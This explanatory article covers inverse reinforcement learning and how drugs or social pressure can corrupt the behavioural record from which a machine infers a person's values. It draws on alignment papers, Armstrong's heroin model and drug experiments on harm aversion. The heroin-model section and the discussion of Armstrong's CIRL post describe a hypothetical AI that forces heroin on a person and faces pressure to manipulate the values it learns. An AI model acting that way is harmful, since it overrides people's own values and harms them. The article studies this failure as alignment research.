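# Learning Human Values from Manipulated Behaviour: Drugs, Social Influence and a Person's Sober Values

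## How can a drug or social pressure mislead a machine that learns values from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person values from their recorded behaviour. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down themselves. Few people could write a formula for a good drive across town, for example, but IRL can estimate what drivers prefer from the routes they take. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route quality improved by 16 to 24%.

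Some AI safety researchers, most prominently Stuart Russell, have proposed using IRL to teach powerful AI systems what humans value in general. This assumes that recorded behaviour expresses people's own values. A drug or a domineering group can make that assumption false. The person acts for a while on values they did not hold before, and because their behaviour is still being recorded, the learner infers that the altered values are their own.

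### States, actions and rewards

IRL describes a person's behaviour as a sequence of situations and choices. A *state* is the situation at one moment, an *action* is something the person can do in that state, and a *transition function* gives the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. In a 2017 essay on how IRL goes wrong, Steinhardt and Evans use driving as an example. The state is the car's location and orientation, the actions are signals to the steering wheel and brake, and the transition function is a model of how the car moves. A *trajectory* is the time-ordered record of states and actions, such as one whole drive. A *demonstration* is any recorded behaviour from which a learner infers values.

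A *reward function* is a numerical description of how much each outcome or action is worth to a person. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. IRL instead infers the reward function from behaviour. Because nobody can observe a reward function directly, the learner needs a *choice model*, an assumed rule for how a person with given values would act. The learner relies on this rule for every conclusion about values, so an error in the rule leads to an error about what the person values.

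### The noisy-choice formula

A rule on which people always take their best option would fail at the first slip of the hand. Most IRL work assumes something looser, that people choose better options more often. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out the usual version, the Boltzmann model. In its simplest form it reads:

P(a) = exp(β · R(a)) / Σ exp(β · R(b))

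P(a) is the probability that the person picks action a, and R(a) is the reward of that action. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets, so each extra unit of reward multiplies an action's weight by the same factor. The sum Σ runs over every action b open to the person, including a, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The coefficient β measures how reliably the person follows their own values. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to choosing the best option every time. When an action has later consequences, R(a) is replaced by a total that includes the reward the person can expect afterwards.

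With two options, only the gap d between their rewards matters:

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), which rearranges to βd = ln(P(a) / P(b))

A learner uses the rearranged formula to estimate the strength of a preference. It counts how often the person chose each option, then takes the logarithm of the ratio. Rawat and Rust stress that choice frequencies reveal only differences in value, not absolute levels. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person whose choices are more or less random than the learner assumes looks like someone with a rescaled reward, because β and the reward enter the formula only as a product. A unit of preference therefore has no meaning until someone fixes β. Setting β to 1 gives a convenient scale on which each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

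Frequencies are unreliable when the learner has seen only a few choices, so it does better to keep track of many candidate reward functions. Jeon and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule. Each candidate starts with a prior probability. The learner multiplies this by the probability of the observed choices if that candidate were correct, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

The randomness in the standard versions of the formula does not account for the effect of a drug. Economists, who arrived at the same formula separately, interpret the randomness as momentary factors that the person can see and the observer cannot. Rawat and Rust note that the usual models treat these factors as independent from one decision to the next, mostly because this makes the computation easier. But a drug pushes every choice in the same direction for hours, so averaging over more choices does not cancel its effect.

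### The drugged demonstrator

A person who cares a great deal about not harming others might take a drug, become aggressive, and for some hours intend to hurt people. A learner whose demonstrations all come from those hours cannot recover the person's *sober values*, the values they act on when free of the drug. The sober reward function produced none of the recorded choices, so they carry no information about it unless the learner already has a theory of what the drug does. More demonstrations from the same hours would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

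*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines a person's reward function in a particular cognitive state as whatever the best available learning technique would output about how the person, in that state, evaluates events. By this definition, a person has one reward function when sober and another when drugged, but a standard IRL method can represent only one. Better models of human error do not automatically help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists several earlier attempts to model people's uncertainty and suboptimal choices, and observes that they all assume a person's way of acting stays fixed over time, which is not true when a drug changes it.

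Social pressure can have the same effect as the drug. A recruit whose unit admires brutality may come to want to hurt prisoners, and the recruit's behaviour in the unit would then mislead a learner just as behaviour under the drug does. Psychologists also have "value-manipulation tasks", which aim to change how important a value is to participants. *Value shift* is the neutral term for any such change in the values a person acts on. The narrower term *manipulation* means an influence that produces a value shift without going through the person's own considered judgement.

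*Considered values* are the ones a person would endorse after informed reflection, and they can differ from sober values. Someone may hold a grudge against a brother for twenty years while sober, then drop it after an afternoon of honest thought. Steinhardt and Evans report that various authors treat choices made with sufficient reflection as a reliable indicator of a person's true values, on the premise that people tend to decide more in keeping with their values when they put more effort into a decision. Removing the drug's effects from the behavioural record lets a machine learn sober values at best. The person might not endorse those values on reflection, and plenty of ordinary sober behaviour is not what people would endorse if they thought it through.

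It also matters whether the manipulation wears off. If it does, the person's earlier reward function returns, and a long enough record includes sober behaviour from before and after the manipulation. Long records may therefore help, and might even show the person taking the drug. If the manipulation is permanent, every new demonstration reflects the altered values, which look stable, and the only sober behaviour is in the past. People also change their minds for good reasons, so a learner meant to infer their current values should favour recent demonstrations. But if the change came from permanent manipulation, this discounts the only evidence of what the person valued before.

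### What a mixed record yields

Suppose that on each of 1,000 occasions a person can either harm someone or refrain, and that β is 1. When sober, they prefer refraining by 2 units, so they refrain with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88% of the time. The drug reverses the preference to −2, and they refrain 12% of the time. If they are drugged on 300 of the occasions, they refrain on about 617 of the 700 sober occasions and 36 of the 300 drugged ones, or about 65.2% of the time overall. A learner with no record of the drug takes the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.652 / 0.348), and estimates the preference at about 0.63 units instead of 2.

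| Share of the record that is drugged | Occasions on which the person refrains | Inferred preference for refraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.00 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.42 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 12% | −2.00 |

The person acts on a strong preference for refraining most of the time and on its opposite for the rest, so the mild preference of 0.63 that the learner infers does not describe them at any time. It is also lower than the time-weighted average of the two preferences, which is 0.8, because the logarithm falls steeply when a few exceptions are added to a nearly uniform record. The first few drugged hours therefore lower the estimate by more than their share of the record would suggest. This effect is larger for stronger preferences. A person with a sober preference of 4 units refrains 98% of the time when sober, but if a drug reverses that preference for a tenth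 of the record, the learner infers about 2.05, roughly half the true strength.

A learner that also estimates β can make a different mistake. It can keep the preference at 2 and attribute the 65% to carelessness, with β at about 0.31. It then concludes that the person cares about others but often slips, which is more favourable but still false. If the person was drugged throughout the record, carelessness can't explain the behaviour, because no positive β turns a preference of −2 into one of +2.

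### Other ways behaviour misleads

People's actions can be a poor guide to their values even without drugs or social pressure. Steinhardt and Evans sort a learner's errors by what it gets wrong about the person: the actions open to them, the information they have, or their long-term plans. For example, suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed, believing it is still open. A learner that assumes the person has full knowledge has to explain the trip by some other preference, such as a liking for walks.

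Poor planning misleads a learner in a similar way. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, a character called Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days of waiting, a learner that assumes she plans well apart from random noise is very confident that the task matters less to her than the effort it takes. When she finally does the work, the estimate jumps back to about where it started, because the learner now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A second learner allows that Alice might give too much weight to immediate effort, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the task. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a planner who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a poor reward without noticing a better one further off. The Boltzmann learner takes this as evidence that the two rewards are close in value. Across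 the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person's irrationality hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

Limited attention can also mislead the machine. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies simulated drivers who have limited attention and face icy patches on the road. IRL assumes that the drivers notice everything, and the researchers let it explain their driving with a bonus for visiting ice. According to the paper, there may always be a sensible reward function that fits such behaviour. IRL can therefore misinterpret a lapse of attention as a preference for ice.

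Norms and temptation are the remaining usual reasons a person's behaviour can mislead a machine about their values. A guest eats a dish he dislikes because refusing would offend the host. An addict takes a dose because of a strong immediate craving, though she knows exactly what it does to her health and still cares about that.

In all these cases the person's values stay the same, but something keeps their actions from fully reflecting those values. A good enough choice model could, in principle, account for this and infer the values correctly. Manipulation changes the values themselves. While a person is drugged, the noisy-choice formula may describe them perfectly, with the right β and no false beliefs, and the learner will still infer a reward function that the sober person would find appalling. This distinction is not always sharp. An addict's craving, for example, has a chemical cause.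 A recruit who only pretends to enjoy cruelty is following a norm, while one who has come to enjoy it has undergone a value shift, but the two may look the same to an observer.

Researchers disagree about how much a wrong choice model matters in general. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions vary continuously, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model while the inferred reward is off by more than half the largest possible squared distance. Their example is contrived, because it alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. They also prove that under a smoothness condition (roughly, that raising the reward of an option never makes the person less inclined to choose it), the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Skalse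 and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that the second result assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack, and that it measures distance in a way that can put two rewards close together even when they rank courses of action in opposite orders. In their own analysis, very mild errors in the choice model can produce very large errors in the reward.

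Even if the hopeful result holds, it helps little when the demonstrations are manipulated. If the target is the person's sober values, drugged behaviour counts as a departure from the model. Hong and colleagues measure this departure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when model and behaviour agree. In the worked example, it is about 0.43 for a person who flips a coin and 1.52 for the drugged person. Because the bound is proportional to the model's error, it allows a large error in the inferred values when the divergence is that high.

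### Whether values shifted, and which ones count

Much of the trouble so far comes from information missing from the record, which also happens where no drug is involved. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the data set leaves out blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that 25% of the doctors act suboptimally. An equally good explanation is that every doctor chose well for a reason missing from the data. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so the analyst has to decide whether to trust the data collection or the doctors. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, likewise warn that, in travel data,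 a flexible reward function can absorb the effects of observation errors and of options the traveller never had.

With the doctors, adding the missing column for blood pressure solves the problem. Blood pressure was their reason for choosing A, and a single reward function that includes it explains every decision. Adding a column for the drug also lets the learner fit the data very well, using a reward function under which this person prefers to refrain from harm when sober and to cause it when drugged. But although the drug explains the violence, the sober person would not accept it as a reason for violence, and a machine that served this reward function would help the person hurt someone when drugged.

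So whether a person's values changed is a separate question from which values should count. The first is a question of fact about the person, and a sufficiently rich record might help answer it. The second is partly about what makes values someone's own. A person who gives up meat after a year of reading and argument and a person permanently altered by a drug both leave records with an abrupt change in the middle. A learner could date both changes to the day and still not know that it should follow the new values in the first case and, quite possibly, the old ones in the second.

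## Why is predicting behaviour perfectly not enough to find a person's own values?

For some uses of IRL, predicting behaviour well is enough. If an engineer wants a robot arm to copy a skilled welder, the inferred reward function can miss what the welder cares about, as long as the arm welds well. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish this kind of imitation from using IRL to find out what someone wants, which requires the inferred values to be the true ones.

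A machine could know exactly what a person would do in every situation, drugged and sober, and still fail to work out what they care about. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a small model in which this knowledge makes the machine's decision worse.

### The heroin model

In Armstrong's post, *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*, an AI can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The person then seeks out heroin strongly or moderately, shows indifference, or avoids it moderately or strongly. These responses have almost no value in themselves, but they reveal the person's preferences. In this model, a person forced to take heroin strongly seeks more, while a person left alone moderately avoids it.

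The AI starts with a list of utility functions (here the same as reward functions) that the person might have. In the five simple ones, the person strongly prefers heroin, U(++); prefers it, U(+); is indifferent, U(0); prefers to avoid it, U(−); or strongly prefers to avoid it, U(−−). Under U(++), forcing heroin on the person is worth 2 and not forcing it is worth −2. Under U(−), forcing it is worth −1 and not forcing it is worth 1.

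The list also includes compound utilities, which combine one preference for the case where the AI forces heroin with another for the case where it doesn't. Under U(++,−), the person strongly wants heroin if the AI has forced it on them and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. Forcing is then worth 2 and not forcing is worth 1, because the person gets what they prefer in each case. There are 25 such pairs, although five of them, such as U(+,+), repeat a simple utility.

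The AI models the person as rational, always giving the response that fits their utility function. It also treats that function as something its own actions cannot change.

Suppose the AI doesn't yet know how people react to heroin, but has a rough idea that they think it is bad. It gives U(−−) and U(−) a probability of 0.45 each. Armstrong then bounds the value of each action by treating the remaining 10% as if the person loved heroin:

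Forcing: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

Not forcing: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

Forcing is worth at most −1.15 and not forcing at least 1.15, so the AI leaves the person alone.

Now suppose that before acting, the AI learns exactly how people react. U(−−) predicts strong avoidance in both cases and is wrong both times. U(−) is right about the person left alone but wrong about the person given heroin. The choice model allows no mistakes, so one wrong prediction rules out a candidate, and only U(++,−) remains. Its probability rises to 1 from any nonzero starting value. Forcing heroin on the person is now worth 2 and not forcing it is worth 1, so the AI forces it.

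Every prediction this AI makes about the person is correct. Armstrong blames the choice model, which leaves out that forced heroin overwrites the person's utility function. On a better choice model, the person seeks more heroin after a forced dose whatever they valued before, so only the moderate avoidance is evidence about their values. With the post's own starting probabilities, U(−) would then have a probability of at least 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%. Forcing would be worth at most about −0.45 and not forcing exactly 1, so an AI with this model and the same complete knowledge of people's reactions would leave the person alone.

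Observing more behaviour won't make the AI switch from the bad choice model to the good one. As Armstrong points out, any behaviour is compatible with the person being rational if their utility function is complicated enough.

### Two explanations with the same predictions

The explanations "heroin overwrote this person's values" and "this person always valued having heroin after being given it" both predict that the person will strongly seek heroin after a forced dose and mildly avoid it otherwise. Further experiments don't help decide between them, because either explanation can be adjusted to fit whatever the experimenter finds. If larger doses produce more seeking, for example, it could be because the overwriting effect grows with the dose or because the person's original preference for heroin does.

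Explanations that predict the same behaviour can still lead a machine to act differently. A related post, *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values*, gives the expected reward under three such explanations in an example where an AI can inject a person with heroin.

| Account of the person's behaviour after an injection | Reward if the AI injects | Reward if it doesn't | Better action |
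|---|---|---|---|
| The person rationally pursues values that favour this behaviour after an injection | 1 | 1/2 | Inject |
| The injection forces the behaviour, which happens to be exactly right for those values | 1 | 1/2 | Inject |
| The injection forces the behaviour, which is bad for the person's values | 0 | 1/2 | Don't inject |

The post adds a stranger possibility, that people want opioids above all and that going without an injection overrides their rationality. Their sober avoidance of heroin would then be the malfunction. Hardly anyone would believe this, but it fits the behaviour as well as the other explanations do. Labelling half of the behavioural record "sober" therefore doesn't by itself show that this half reflects the person's own values.

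### Objections to the model

The weakest part of the heroin model is probably the value of 2 that the AI assigns to the forced dose. One commenter imagines a drug whose only effect is to cure its own very unpleasant withdrawal symptoms. Suppose life is worth 0 both without the drug and with a steady supply of it, while withdrawal is worth −10. Anyone who has taken the drug will then seek it desperately, and rationally, without any change in values, yet nobody gains by being introduced to it. The AI in the heroin model would still infer a value of 2 for the forced dose from this desperate seeking.

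Choices reveal only differences between the options open to a person, and here the person never gets to choose whether the AI forces heroin on them. Subtracting 10 from every outcome that follows a forced dose would not change how attractive the five responses are relative to each other, but it would reverse the AI's decision. Armstrong's model therefore needs a rule for converting how vigorously someone pursues something into a level of welfare, and behaviour doesn't supply one. The lack of such a rule makes it less certain that a real AI would force the heroin, but it doesn't make the person's values any easier to infer.

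Another commenter does not think the person is irrational, since avoiding heroin until you are addicted is a reasonable policy. On this view, heroin modifies utility functions, and the AI might as well replace the person with something easier to satisfy, such as a rock. Armstrong replies that people feel heroin replaces someone's values, but a composite utility function predicts the same behaviour, so the observer needs prior assumptions about what counts as irrational.

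In a third comment, the AI gives someone a single sock instead of heroin, and they go looking for another. The formal structure is the same, but it may now describe something perfectly acceptable. So a learner can't just discount every preference that appears only after exposure, because that would discard a newly acquired taste for opera along with the addiction. Telling the AI that manipulation is bad, as another commenter suggests, doesn't help either, because under its own model the AI is only doing what the person's desires indicate and isn't manipulating anyone. Armstrong concludes that you can't derive what a person wants from what they did.

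AI safety researchers Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano objected instead that nobody proposes to build such an AI. They were commenting on a companion post, Armstrong (2016), *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. In cooperative IRL, a machine tries to serve a reward function that only the person knows. Armstrong argued in the post that such a machine would be under pressure to manipulate what it learns.

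Taylor answered with a counter-model. The AI thinks there is a 40% chance that the person likes heroin, which would make a dose worth 5, and a 60% chance that they dislike it, which would make it worth −5. The person reports their preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had heroin. A dose has an expected value of −1, compared with 0 for no dose, and the AI learns the same amount either way, so it doesn't give one. Taylor accepts that if the AI had already given the heroin and the person then said they liked it, the AI would believe them, raising its probability that they like heroin from 40% to about 73%. But the AI has no reason to give heroin to get that report, because it doesn't foresee the report.

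Armstrong replied that his AI does foresee it. The AI believes that the person likes heroin given some minor fact X, which happens to be true whenever the AI forces the dose. Taylor suspected that this meant running two contradictory models, one to predict behaviour and another to infer values from it, and said that as far as she knew no one had advocated this as a good way to learn human values. Christiano similarly argued that there is normally a single model, in which values are a hidden cause of behaviour. If an AI with such a model doesn't recognise its own influence on what the person says, it won't try to exert that influence. Christiano could not construct a Bayesian agent that behaved as Armstrong described. Armstrong denied that there was any contradiction, arguing that compound preferences, such as liking heroin given X, reconcile perfect rationality with accurate prediction. He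 also gave the simpler case of someone who reports being blissfully happy with a gun to their head, where a model that assumes people are always rational implies that they enjoy being threatened.

The heroin model came out of this exchange and addresses part of the complaint. It uses one coherent set of probabilities and treats values as fixed before the AI acts, yet the AI still forces heroin on the person. Taylor and Christiano are right that its choice model is poor. But Taylor's AI behaves well partly because it predicts badly. It assigns only a 44% chance to a person saying they like heroin after being given it, when in Armstrong's world this is close to certain. Adding compound preferences would correct that prediction but recreate the heroin model. The designers of Taylor's AI could add an overwriting effect instead, but they would then be relying on an assumption that the data did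 not provide.

The two sides hardly disagreed on this last point. Taylor's first comment was that even unlimited data might not distinguish people who like apples from people who don't but irrationally act as if they do. Christiano doubted that anyone could specify a good enough model of how behaviour depends on values.

### The general result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a way of behaving. The planner contains the person's rationality, biases and weaknesses. A learner sees only the behaviour, written π, and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the learner already knows π perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn from watching.

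Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. A machine that picks one anyway and pursues it may give up at least half as much reward as it would with the worst possible choice.

The ambiguities in ordinary IRL are milder. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and observing someone in many environments can often resolve the other ambiguities. Here the ambiguity matters, and observing more environments doesn't resolve it, because the planner can be irrational in every environment.

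When too many explanations fit, the usual response is to prefer a simple one, but here the result is surprising. The following pairs all produce exactly the behaviour of a person who refrains from harming others when sober and harms them when drugged.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always produces this behaviour | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for refraining when sober and for harming when drugged, 0 otherwise |
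| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for refraining when sober and for harming when drugged, 0 otherwise |
| Follows the reward when sober, but the drug forces harm | 1 for refraining, drugged or sober, and 0 for harming |

The first three pairs are degenerate. They only restate the behaviour, so we can't learn from them how well the person pursues their values. But they are also very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding one step to such a program, running the planner on the reward function, turns it into a program for the person's behaviour. No pair's description can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The degenerate pairs add only a line or so to that description, so they are close to the minimum.

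With just two situations, the realistic pair at the bottom of the table is hardly longer than the others. For a whole human being, it would be noticeably longer because it would have to record where and how much the person goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann use the anchoring bias to show how much detail this takes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner has to include the size of that effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This half of the argument is a conjecture, which they support with examples but do not prove. It also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer was the shortest program.

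Another part of the result does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the reward function in any realistic pair and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour is identical and the program is only a few symbols longer. The explanation that someone is kind and fairly good at it is then about as simple as the explanation that they are cruel and very consistently fail at it. We can't choose between these explanations by preferring the simpler one, and they are exactly the alternatives that matter when a drug reverses someone's values.

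In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply their framework to drugs, with an agent that can override a person's behaviour by means such as injections or brain surgery. The appendix contains the same three accounts as the heroin table above. They also note that the behaviour rules out a fully rational person whose values stay the same throughout, since such a person would act the same way with and without the override. So the behaviour can show that either the person's values or how they act on them changed, but not which.

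### Learning the biases from data

The theorem covers learners that assume nothing about the planner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how well a learner does with modest assumptions. The experiments simulated people moving around small grid worlds in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The twelve types of simulated people included perfect planners, people who were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or tempted by nearby rewards, and a noisy version of each. A neural network had to learn both how they planned and what they wanted.

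Every version of Shah and colleagues' method assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version, the learner was also given the true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks, so it could study how the person planned in those tasks before inferring the rewards in the rest. The other version gave the learner no rewards but assumed that people are close to rational, so the learner started from a network trained to imitate a perfect planner.

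They scored each version by the share of the available reward that a machine would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred values. Learning the biases helped. The version with known rewards scored 89.5% on average and the version that started from rationality scored 86.4%, while the same network scored 79.7% when trained on the standard noisy-choice assumption and 67.0% when trained on the assumption of perfect planning. But the neural network planned imperfectly, which lowered its scores considerably. With perfectly rational demonstrators, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, while both learning methods scored about 87%.

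They also removed the rational starting point and let the network learn planning and rewards together. This version predicted what people would do in new grid worlds better than any other, for all twelve types. For the perfect planners, it was right 72% of the time, against 64% for the version that started from rationality. But it was among the worst at inferring values, which illustrates the theorem in a real learning system. A machine pursuing the values it inferred collected only 2.6% of the available reward.

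None of the simulated people underwent a value shift. If one did, and pursued violence competently while drugged, their behaviour would look close to rational. A learner that starts by assuming rationality would probably infer, more confidently than before, that they value violence.

Knowing some rewards could help. If researchers had drugged behaviour from many tasks, each labelled with the person's sober values, the network could learn the drug's effect as one more bias and correct for it in new tasks. This would only work if the drug acted the same way across tasks and left some trace of the sober values in the behaviour. A drug that reversed those values would leave a trace, but one that completely overwrote them would not. The researchers would still have to decide to label the tasks with sober values rather than drugged ones.

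### When a wrong choice model does little harm

The most hopeful result is still the guarantee from Hong and colleagues that limits the error in the inferred reward. In full, it reads:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence between the model and the person

The number c measures how strongly the reward shapes the probability of each action. The guarantee assumes smoothness, meaning that c is above zero for both the assumed model and the real person. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem where this condition fails, because going up is best if the reward is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. They warn that anyone who relies on the guarantee in such cases could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

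In their grid-world experiments, simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping or gave too much weight to nearby rewards, and small errors in the assumed model of their behaviour led to only small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the researchers moved the assumed model closer to how these people really played, the learner got better at inferring where they were trying to land. In both experiments, the demonstrators had mistaken beliefs, poor foresight or too little practice, but what they wanted did not change.

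For the drug that reverses a preference of 2 units for refraining from harm, suppose the learner knows that the strength of the preference lies between −2 and 2. The condition then holds, with c at about 0.105. The divergence is 1.52, as before, so the guarantee is that the squared error is at most 29. This is true but rules out no possible error, because the largest squared error in that range is 16, the square of the distance from −2 to 2. The learner makes exactly that error.

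The guarantee doesn't apply if the drug overwrites values instead of reversing them. Everyone who takes such a drug behaves the same way whatever they valued before, as in Armstrong's corrected heroin model. The sober reward doesn't affect the behaviour, so c is zero and every sober reward function fits equally well.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test for which wrong choice models are harmless. Two reward functions count as equivalent if they rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. For a standard noisy-choice learner, a wrong model does no harm exactly when the person's real behaviour is what the learner would have expected from someone with an equivalent reward function. They also prove that only three kinds of change keep the order intact, alone or in combination:

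- multiplying all rewards by a positive number
- adding bonuses for reaching certain states that the person pays back on leaving them
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same

A learner that has the wrong value for β passes this test, because the error only rescales the rewards. By the same reasoning, a learner that ignores the effect of a sedative also passes if the drug only makes the person's choices more random and affects all of them equally. A drug that reverses values multiplies the rewards by −1, which the test doesn't allow. Skalse and Abate's later analysis measures the distance between reward functions from 0, when they give the same ranking, to 1. A complete reversal has a distance of 1, so a guarantee that the error stays below 1 can't cover it.

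The learner also fails the test, though less obviously, when the person was drugged for only 30% of the record. It inferred a preference of 0.63 for refraining from harm, instead of the sober value of 2. This preference has the right sign but is too weak relative to the person's other values. Suppose the person also values a free hour at 1 unit, drugged or sober, and the learner infers this correctly. A machine acting on the inferred values would harm someone to save the person an hour, whereas the sober person would give up the hour to avoid the harm.

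### Assumptions from outside the record

People work out each other's values all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and argue that people didn't get them from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research showing that the agreement has limits. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known gambling puzzle. Asking people what they value doesn't avoid the problem, since even the order of the questions can change the answers.

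A learner might do better with evidence about how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one combination of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money, and judges from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the stronger one. She would call in either case. But if Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose.

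Even then, we would need to be sure that the parts of the program did what their names suggested, and the parts of a human brain have no such names. For a drug, the nearest equivalent to reading the code is knowing whether it changes what people want or only their patience, beliefs or self-control.

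## What do drugs change: values, patience, beliefs or self-control?

Experiments can supply some of this knowledge. Researchers randomly give volunteers a drug or a placebo and compare their choices, and a well-designed task can narrow down which part of the decision the drug affected. The experiment closest to the drugged demonstrator problem is about causing pain for money. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) used people's choices on a drug or a placebo to infer how much they dislike inflicting pain, which is IRL on a small scale.

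### The price of a shock

Each volunteer was a "decider", paired with an anonymous "receiver" they never met. The researchers first adjusted an electric shock to the wrist until the decider found it mildly painful. The decider then made 172 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The money always went to the decider, while the shocks went to the decider in half the choices and to the receiver in the other half. At the end, a computer selected one choice and the researchers carried it out, so any choice could have real consequences.

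In one study, 89 healthy people took either a placebo or 30 mg of citalopram, an antidepressant that strengthens the effects of serotonin. In the other, 86 people took either a placebo or 150 mg of levodopa, a Parkinson's drug that raises dopamine levels. Serotonin and dopamine are chemicals that brain cells use to signal to each other. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken the drug and who had taken the placebo.

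The choice model has this core:

ΔV = (1 − κ) · Δm − κ · Δs

ΔV is how much the decider gains by switching from the default option to the alternative, Δm is the difference in money, and Δs is the difference in shocks. The parameter κ (kappa) measures harm aversion. When κ is 0, the decider accepts any number of shocks for a profit, and as κ approaches 1, they will give up more and more money to avoid a single shock. Each decider has one κ for their own shocks and another for the receiver's. The full model also allows losses to have more weight than gains. It converts ΔV into a probability of switching using the two-option noisy-choice formula, with a small allowance for lapses of attention. The model correctly predicted about 85% of the choices.

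When ΔV is zero, the decider doesn't mind which option they get, and the price of a shock is κ / (1 − κ). In the citalopram study, the average price for the receiver's shocks was 44p per shock without the drug and 73p with it. If we count money in pounds and leave out the extra weight on losses, κ is about 0.31 without the drug and 0.42 with it.

| | Placebo | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| Price per shock to oneself | 35p | 60p |
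| Price per shock to the receiver | 44p | 73p |

Over the whole experiment, people on citalopram chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the receiver than people on the placebo. A learner trained only on the citalopram choices would infer that these people care much more about a stranger's pain than they do when sober. So a drug can also make a person look kinder, and checking demonstrations only for suspicious cruelty would miss this effect.

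Levodopa had a weaker effect. On the placebo, people demanded about 10p more per shock to hurt the receiver than to hurt themselves. On levodopa, this extra care for others disappeared, and people chose about ten more shocks for the receiver over the experiment. The gap between the two κ values changed significantly, but neither value did on its own. A direct test of whether the two drugs affected this gap differently was inconclusive.

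### Explanations that leave values alone

Citalopram's effect on harm aversion doesn't seem to come from making the shocks hurt more, because Crockett and colleagues found no difference in pain thresholds between drug and placebo in either study. The drugs also had no significant effect on how much more heavily people weighed losses than gains. People on citalopram felt slightly more "feeble", "troubled" and "incompetent", but the drug's effect on harm aversion remained after the researchers controlled for mood.

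A change in impulsiveness could also explain citalopram's effect. A drug that makes people slower to act will reduce harm in any task where harming someone takes an action. The researchers therefore made the decider press a key to increase the number of shocks in half of the choices and to reduce it in the other half. A general reluctance to press keys would lead to fewer shocks in the first case and more in the second. Citalopram's effect didn't follow this pattern, so impulsiveness can't explain it.

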